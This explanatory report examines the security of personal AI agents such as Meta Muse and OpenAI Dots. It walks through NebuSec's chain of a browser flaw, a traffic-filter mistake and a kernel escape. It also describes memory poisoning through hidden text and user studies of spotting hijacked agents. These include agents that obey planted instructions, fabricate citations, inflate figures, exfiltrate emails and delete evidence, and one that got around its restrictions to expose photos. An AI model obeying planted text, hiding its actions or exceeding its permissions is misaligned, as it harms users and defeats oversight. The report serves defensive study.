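|---|---|---|
| The container's browser | Muse uses Chromium to turn web pages into PDFs, and a flaw in it let a prepared page run code during the export | Control inside the container |
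| Sentinel | It put certain outgoing requests in the wrong category | The user's conversations and stored memories, sent to an outside server with no approval prompt |
| The container's walls | A flaw in the Linux kernel let the code break out | Full control of the virtual machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel |

The researchers could both read and change the conversations and memories. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ больше нельзя верить* ("AI can no longer be trusted") that NebuSec used its own automated tool to develop its kernel exploits, which worked in more than 99.9% of its tests.

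The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes the theft of the conversations first and mentions the browser flaw only as part of the takeover of the machine. Cornelißen and Antipov both start with the browser flaw, which explains where the requests that got past Sentinel came from.

The order affects what kind of attack this was. Cornelißen states that the attack came through a browser, not a prompt. If so, it closely resembles Rehberger's archive, which ran his code on a programmer's computer without Claude Code obeying a hostile instruction. It is unclear from the three reports whether text on the page got Muse to make the PDF or the user asked for one. But even if the model had ignored every planted instruction, the attack could still have worked whenever a user wanted to save a malicious page.

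This was a laboratory demonstration, and the researchers did not get beyond one user's virtual machine to the underlying server or anyone else's agent. NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed every flaw before publication, but as of late November Meta had not publicly confirmed this. Cornelißen writes that, according to NebuSec, the attack affected no real users, while The Hacker News points out that NebuSec's write-up doesn't say whether anyone's data was taken before the repairs. Nobody has published evidence that any data was taken.

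### What an altered memory can do

Being able to change the conversations may be worse than being able to steal them, though most of the coverage concentrated on the theft. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attack saved in a mock-up assistant's notes could survive a reset. Muse depends on its memory much more than that mock-up did. Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises an agent that learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way", so a false memory could influence its work for as long as it remained stored.

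An attacker can plant a false memory in an AI assistant without breaking into a machine. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* explains this for general readers with an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a document in which hidden text recommends a company called ABC Travel Support for urgent changes to travel plans. The assistant can't tell hidden text from visible text, so it saves the recommendation as a useful fact about the user's organisation. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant tells them to contact ABC Travel Support.

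This is a good example for the public because nothing suspicious happens at the moment of harm. The user asks a sensible question and gets a plausible answer, and the hostile document is a month old. Someone carefully watching the agent handle the cancelled flight would see no attack. Sentinel would help little, because the only thing that leaves the machine is an answer to its owner.

Fixing a browser also doesn't remove false entries already written to a user's memory. An attacker with NebuSec's access could also have altered the conversation history, perhaps adding a message in which the user appears to approve regular payments to a new supplier. The model reads this history as part of its context and may be unable to distinguish the false message from those the user wrote. To find such a change, someone would have to compare the memory with a copy from before the attack, or the user would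 have to read through it and spot the error.

### Several protections on one kernel

NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed and that the attack still succeeded. That overstates how well Sentinel worked, since it wrongly let private conversations out, but it fairly describes the design as a whole, in which every protection was switched on. Cornelißen said the attack succeeded because the researchers broke each layer individually and no layer made up for the failure of the one before.

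Assuming that the agent may be compromised is good practice, but it doesn't establish what else may be compromised. The credential store, the saved files and Sentinel all relied on the kernel to keep the container isolated. A container has its own files but shares a kernel with the rest of its machine, so anyone who controls the kernel controls everything that runs on that machine.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three protections. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. But for the theft of credentials from Muse, the calculation is

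$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{browser}) \times P(\text{kernel} \mid \text{browser}) \times P(\text{Sentinel} \mid \text{kernel})$$

and the last term is 1, because an attacker who controls the kernel can simply go around Sentinel. The chance is therefore one in a hundred. Someone who counted the boxes in a diagram of Muse would have overestimated its protection tenfold.

Cornelißen recommends putting the control on outgoing traffic outside the virtual machine, where an attacker who breaks into the machine can't reach it. He also advises developers who keep credentials on the same machine to make them expire quickly and give them few rights, with access only to the accounts the agent needs. Both suggestions extend Meta's assumption to the case where the attacker controls the whole machine. They would not have stopped the theft of the conversations, which relied on the browser flaw and Sentinel's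 mistake but didn't require that level of control.

The layers still did some good, because NebuSec needed several flaws to get through them. By contrast, if a hostile page runs code through the browser of an OpenClaw agent with no sandbox, the attacker can reach whatever the agent can on its owner's computer without finding a second flaw. The flaws NebuSec used were also faults in ordinary software, unlike a model's tendency to follow planted text. An exploit for such a fault may work 99.9% of the time, but it stops working for every user once the vendor has corrected the code. Meta runs the machines itself, so it doesn't have to wait for millions of people to install an update.

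The boundary around the virtual machine held, but Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that engineers found several flaws in it in the weeks before the release. According to a source at Meta and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Teams began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Koebler notes that such a push isn't necessarily unusual before a major release, but his source complained of "half-baked protections". A flaw in this boundary could have exposed many people at once, whereas NebuSec's attack exposed one person at a time. Meta pays its highest reward, $300,000, for finding such a flaw.

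### What the headlines told people

At launch, the headline on ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) repeated the company's main message. Eleven weeks later, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that "just a single malicious web page" was enough. That was true of the demonstration, but "can be hacked" in the headline suggests that the attack still worked, and NebuSec had said four days earlier that the flaws were fixed. The Hacker News worded it better, writing that a page "let researchers hijack" Muse.

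Antipov's headline adds that one web page made Muse "rewrite its own memories", which sounds as if text on the page had instructed the agent to do so. His article correctly explains that the attackers exploited a browser flaw and could then change the stored data themselves. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that Meta needs a model that is better at resisting malicious instructions, but this attack required fixes to a browser, a traffic filter and a kernel.

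None of these headlines mentioned the stolen credentials. Private chats are easier to picture than a credential store, but an attacker with the credentials for someone's email and shopping accounts can do much more than read old conversations. The headlines therefore understated how serious the problem had been, and they also made it sound more current than it was.

Readers had also seen similar headlines in October, for an unrelated reason. Researchers had accessed 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) named the feature at fault, while *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) blamed the agent, though nobody had hijacked it. Users worried about October's leak could stop sharing chats,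 but they could have done little to prevent November's attack short of disconnecting accounts or not using Muse.

In the podcast episode *Meta Muse* (Eston, 2026), Eston and his co-host Scott Wright argued in October that choosing an agent is a security decision as well as a matter of convenience, because the user delegates authority to it. This advice doesn't depend on any particular flaw, so it still applied after the November repairs.

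### What Meta tells users

Meta sounds more confident about Muse's security to some audiences than to others. Its press release calls Muse "safe, secure, private". Sheasha's post, a twenty-minute read, says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Vishal Shah, the vice-president in charge of AI products, told Reuters that Meta had delayed the launch from April to improve security and that Muse had now reached "the minimum bar". He added that it was "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake". These statements are compatible, but people with the least technical knowledge are the most likely to see only the press release.

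Meta's most specific promise, quoted in Gear Live (2026), is one an ordinary user can understand: "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it." NebuSec's attack exposed two problems with it. When the conversations leaked, the promise was literally true, because Sentinel let them through, but it didn't protect the user. Once the researchers controlled the machine, traffic could bypass Sentinel, so the promise was false. The sentence describes what the design is meant to do, but a user could easily take it as a guarantee.

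Some of the problems arose without an attacker. According to internal posts that Reuters saw, an employee reported in the week of the launch that an agent had got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. A user who has heard only about hackers wouldn't think to be careful with a request like that.

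### Dots

OpenAI offers a similar product called Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release of Dots as a move against Meta. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. The product is also on by default for organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells users that each dot has its own computer and works only with the apps they choose to connect. Users can write Custom Rules about what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. OpenAI promises to help protect users' information and keep them in control of important decisions. Dots have the same main parts as Muse, an isolated computer and a second system that reviews actions. NebuSec's attack raises the question of whether the reviewing system in any such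 product would still work if an attacker took over the agent's computer.

Dots are meant to find tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one that notices a price cut on a television its owner recently bought, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once the owner approves. The dot rightly asks before it does anything in the owner's name. But the owner didn't start the task and hasn't seen the pages the dot read, so they have less to judge the request by than a programmer asked to approve a command while working on their own project.

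Another suggested use is to watch several websites for apartments that fit the user's budget and preferences. OpenAI had used almost the same task a year earlier to explain prompt injection to the public. In its example, one of the listings contained hostile text. No approval prompt would catch such an attack, because the user wanted the agent to recommend an apartment. The user's best protection is to look at some of the other listings.

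## An experiment on whether people notice a hijacked agent

Checking the other apartment listings protects only users who think to do it. Much of the advice about agents also relies on users to notice problems, including OpenAI's suggestion that they watch the agent while it works on a sensitive site. In Anthropic's approval test, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command shown on their screen. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which an attack has already succeeded and the user sees only what the agent returns.

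### Nine tasks with a hidden attack

The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and half used a language model every day. Each person spent about 40 minutes doing three of nine tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The researchers encouraged them in a tutorial to concentrate on the task and did not tell them that the agent would deceive them. The planted attacks had worked 98.9% of the time in earlier tests, so almost everyone received a tainted result.

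| The user's task | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Obeyed white text in a job advertisement and spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose the best job candidate | Obeyed invisible text in a CV and inflated that candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Miscalculated a depression score, so that the patient seemed to be at high risk |
| Assess a programmer's code | Relied on a misleading comment planted in the code |
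| Answer a question with sources | Stopped searching the web and made up its citations |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious package from a planted guide |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Put health details from the first booking into the second |
| Review and answer emails | Sent personal details to an attacker, then deleted the evidence |
| Compare the prices of two rides | Added $10 to one company's fare |

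The first five are indirect prompt injections. In the flight booking, the agent failed to keep two tasks separate, with no attacker involved.

Li and colleagues later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They counted an attack as identified only if the participant could describe it correctly. Among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, the rates were 8.6% for noticing and 2.7% for identifying.

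The 2.7% is the study's best-known result, but it applies only to the group with the weakest warning. It also seems to be a share of attacks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of people. They report 183 people in that group, and no whole number of people out of 183 rounds to 8.6%. But 183 people doing three tasks each makes 549 attacks, and 47 and 15 of those round to 8.6% and 2.7%. Counted by person, 85 of all 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one of their three attacks, which is still poor but much higher than 2.7%.

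### Experts and confident users

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced IT or coding skills noticed attacks less often than everyone else. With the disclaimer, they noticed 6.8% of attacks, against 9.6% for the others, and they also did worse with both of the stronger warnings. When the agent recommended the malicious package, none of the experts in the disclaimer group noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. The researchers attribute this to experts judging the quality of the agent's output without questioning how the agent had produced it.

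The explanation is plausible, but the difference is small. The percentages imply that, across all three warnings, the experts noticed 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and the others noticed 84 of 552 (15.2%). If the two groups were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than one time in five. It is safer to conclude that technical skill gave no visible protection. Formal education didn't either. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

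Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants said they often checked an AI system's work, and a similar share felt confident of spotting problems. Neither answer predicted whether they noticed an attack. People who reported little trust in the agent during a task noticed attacks far more often (23.2% against 7.0%), but they rated their trust after the task, and someone who has just found an invented citation will naturally report less trust.

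The study also claims that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. However, the severity question in the sample questionnaire explains the manipulation before asking how serious it is. The rating therefore reflects what participants thought once they knew about the attack, and is weak evidence of what they were thinking while they worked.

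### Six ways to miss an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues draw six patterns of failure:

- Task-focused tunnelling: the user concentrates on finishing the job and has no attention left for anything else. Only 24% of people shown the opening disclaimer noticed it.
- Partial verification: the user checks the first few results and trusts the rest.
- Utility override: the user knows there is a risk but accepts it because the agent saves so much work.
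- Transparency preference: the user takes a security warning as a sign that the product is well made.
- Algorithmic adherence: the user assumes that an agent that does good work must also be safe.
- Vigilance degradation: the user becomes less careful with each good experience. One teacher used to believe in checking everything two or three times, "but this was just fine".

The researchers think the patterns reinforce one another. In their account, people check a useful agent less, nothing goes wrong, and they eventually leave all judgement to it. A single session can't show this sequence, and the evidence for it is a handful of quotations. The individual patterns are more credible because some of them have been reported elsewhere. For example, some of the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study said they had become less vigilant.

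### Three kinds of warning

Each participant saw one of three warnings:

| Warning | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer, shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| An icon and a reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| A dialog box that interrupts after a suspicious answer and requires a response | 25.0% |

The dialog box also raised the share of attacks that people identified correctly from 2.7% to 17.2%. It helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the answer with sources, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for the emails. To find the false fare, the user would have had to look up the price somewhere else. The samples were small. Only about twenty people did each task with the dialog box, so 15% is about three people.

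Even when software interrupted people to warn them that an answer was suspicious, they reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the attacks. The stronger warnings also often left participants who still missed the attack trusting agents more. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

The comparison between the warnings is less firm than the percentages suggest. Li and colleagues describe random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. Nobody did the tasks without an attack, so some of the "unsure" answers may have been about ordinary oddities in the agent's work. The researchers knew which of the agent's answers were tainted because they had planted the attacks, but a product would need a classifier to decide when to interrupt, and users would learn from each false alarm to dismiss the warning.

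### Would people do better at home?

People might notice a hijacked agent more often in real use, because the participants had nothing of their own at stake. The CVs, the patient and the mailbox were all invented, and a manager who has to work with the person they hire will read the CVs more carefully than someone paid about €9 an hour to play the role. People also know their own affairs, so someone booking their own flight might well notice their heart surgery listed under "special requirements".

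Other features of the experiment probably made people look more alert than they would be at home. Every participant saw some kind of security warning and then had to answer a direct question about anything unusual, which no mail program asks. The sample questionnaire also reveals the attack on one task before the participant answers questions about the next, which gave people reason to be suspicious by the second task. Participants used the agent for well under an hour, so their caution didn't have time to wear down as it might over months of good results.

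The percentages also don't measure how often people will face such attacks, because the study measures what happens after the model has failed. The researchers chose attacks that nearly always worked on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the best current models resist most injections.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with a different design. In it, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and physiological signals as well as their answers. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. The experiment involved no attacker, but a user whose hijacked agent has quietly altered a figure is in much the same position.

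### The fine print

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, tested people and agents on the same attacks. They took 39 tasks from real websites, such as finding an airline booking, and made six hostile versions of each page. In one version, which they call fine-print injection, a pop-up privacy policy contained malicious instructions and a false justification for collecting irrelevant personal data. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for this attack 74% of the time, and those on GPT-4o 67%. OpenAI's Operator fell for it 18% of the time but completed fewer than half of the tasks, because it stopped or asked the user whenever it came across sensitive information.

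The human comparison group was 39 Americans recruited through Prolific. They each did six of the tasks themselves, using an invented identity, and were told to avoid privacy violations. All but one accepted the malicious policy, and 35 also entered private data that the task didn't call for. Most likely they didn't read the fine print, which the agents had read and obeyed. A user checking the agent's work on such a page would probably have accepted the policy too.

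Before and after each task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to let an agent do it. The ratings did not change significantly for any of the six attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that the tasks contained attacks. Participants also never saw an agent at work. They had filled in some forms without apparent trouble, which gave them no reason to change their minds about agents. The result therefore does not show that people still trust an agent after watching it get attacked.

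### A safety guide and ten volunteers

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) presents a guide that explains seven risks in plain language and matches them with seven actions on a one-page card. Its advice includes running OpenClaw under an account without administrator rights, keeping the sandbox on, backing up important files, and paying for the model with prepaid credit so that a runaway agent stops when the credit runs out. An add-on called Aegis4All checks the user's settings, writes safety rules into the agent's instructions and explains how to fix any problems it finds.

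Ten volunteers with no technical background tested the add-on rather than the card alone. They rated their knowledge and attitudes on a five-point scale before and after using the add-on to check and repair a system. The average rose from 3.29 to 3.61. Ratings rose from 3.80 to 4.20 for confidentiality awareness and from 2.90 to 3.60 for the ability to check one's own system, but fell from 3.80 to 3.60 for risk awareness.

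Zheng and colleagues read the fall as a good sign, because participants told them that they had thought they understood the risks until the work showed them gaps in their knowledge. That reading may be right, but with ten people a fall of 0.20 is two points in total, which two participants could produce by each marking one box lower. One person started with an average of 4.9 and went down on seven of the eight items. The rise in confidentiality awareness is four points in total. There was no control group, so some of the changes may come from answering the same questions twice.

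The volunteers' actions are more informative than their self-ratings. All ten ran the check and made at least one repair. Of the seven who said they had understood the instructions, six finished every repair, while none of the three who found them confusing did. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a group this small, but participants reported their understanding afterwards, so failing may have made the instructions seem more confusing.

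The test included no attack, so it can't show whether anyone became safer from prompt injection. The rules the add-on writes for the agent are also only instructions, which the model might not follow. When the researchers tried the add-on on their own machines, it did not carry out the guide's first recommendation, the separate account, because switching accounts would have shut the agent down.

### Common habits

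Ordinary behaviour exposes people to these attacks. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. At work, 39% gave it text, documents or images that someone else had made, and 24% had connected it to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email. Twelve per cent did both. In leisure time, the figures were 35%, 16% and 8%.

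Doing both combines at least two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, although the survey doesn't show whether people did both at once. The survey also predates OpenClaw, Muse and Dots, which are designed to be connected to other services, so the shares are probably higher now. Neither skill with technology nor concern about security predicted who uploaded other people's material. This is unsurprising, because summarising a document someone else wrote is one of the main reasons to use a chatbot.

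### The price of paying attention

Security specialists have often blamed such habits on laziness, but Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are right to reject most security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, while an attack harms only a few people, usually once. Herley calculated that if Americans spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the losses from phishing.

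His reasoning gives a limit on how much time a precaution deserves. Suppose that a share *q* of users fall victim each year, that each loses *L* hours, and that the precaution prevents a share *r* of the harm. It saves more time than it costs only if it takes less than this each day:

$$t = \frac{q \times L \times r}{365}$$

In Herley's example, 1% of users fall victim each year and lose ten hours each. Even advice that worked perfectly would save the average user only about one second a day.

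Watching an agent closely doesn't catch every attack. If users catch attacks as rarely as Li and colleagues' participants did with the disclaimer, the value of watching falls from a second a day to less than a tenth of a second. If instead the victim of an attack loses 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and watching catches a quarter of attacks, it is worth about 25 seconds a day. Someone who watches an agent for ten minutes while it books a flight spends far more time than that, and could have used the time to book the flight themselves.

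Nobody knows the real values of *q* and *L* for agents, and so few victims have been documented that it is hard to argue that *q* is large. But Herley's case is weaker for agents in one respect, because American banks refunded most phishing losses, while no one can undo the theft of a medical record. For an accountant with access to a company's payroll, *L* could be very large, and close attention might be worth the time if it worked.

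### What advice can reasonably ask

Changing a setting takes much less time. Disconnecting a mailbox that an agent doesn't need takes perhaps two minutes, or a third of a second a day over a year, and the setting keeps working when the user is tired or busy. The same goes for prepaid credit, a separate account or a browser's logged-out mode. Zheng and colleagues' volunteers could all change at least one setting, and most could change the rest if they understood the instructions. The larger drawback, as with removing any part of the lethal trifecta, is that the user gives up some of the agent's help.

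Permission settings also tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 16 of 21 agent products let users limit what the agent can reach, but that each time a user chooses "always allow", the limit widens and nothing narrows it again. A vendor could make these permissions expire automatically, so users wouldn't have to do anything.

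People need to know which connections matter, but they may misunderstand them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about where their data goes when a chatbot books a hotel. The participants had a simpler picture of the process, and trusted it more, when the booking tool came from a different company. The interviews were about privacy, but someone who thinks this way is unlikely to disconnect the outside tool first.

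Advice to watch the agent, read every prompt or look out for anything odd depends on vigilance that people didn't show in any of these studies. Sometimes there is also nothing to see, because the agent's final answer hides the attack, as it had to in most of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected. The dialog box worked best where people could check something in front of them, so a specific request such as "open two of the sources before you rely on the answer" is more promising than "be careful".

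When Li and colleagues asked users what protections agents should have, 61% chose real-time warnings and only 32% chose keeping permissions and data separate between apps, although separation is the more promising protection. The researchers propose letting people practise on simulated attacks. With the two stronger warnings, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. But that figure leaves out people who missed the attack, and in the same study people who described themselves as careful noticed no more attacks than anyone else.

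None of these studies tested the names and comparisons that security writers use, and no direct test of them appears to have been published. It is therefore unknown whether people use an agent differently after reading about the lethal trifecta or hearing that prompt injection is like phishing. An experiment could randomly assign people to receive one explanation or none, then have everyone set up an agent for the same job. It should record which accounts they connect rather than how well informed they feel, since some of Li and colleagues' participants felt safer after a warning about an attack they had missed.
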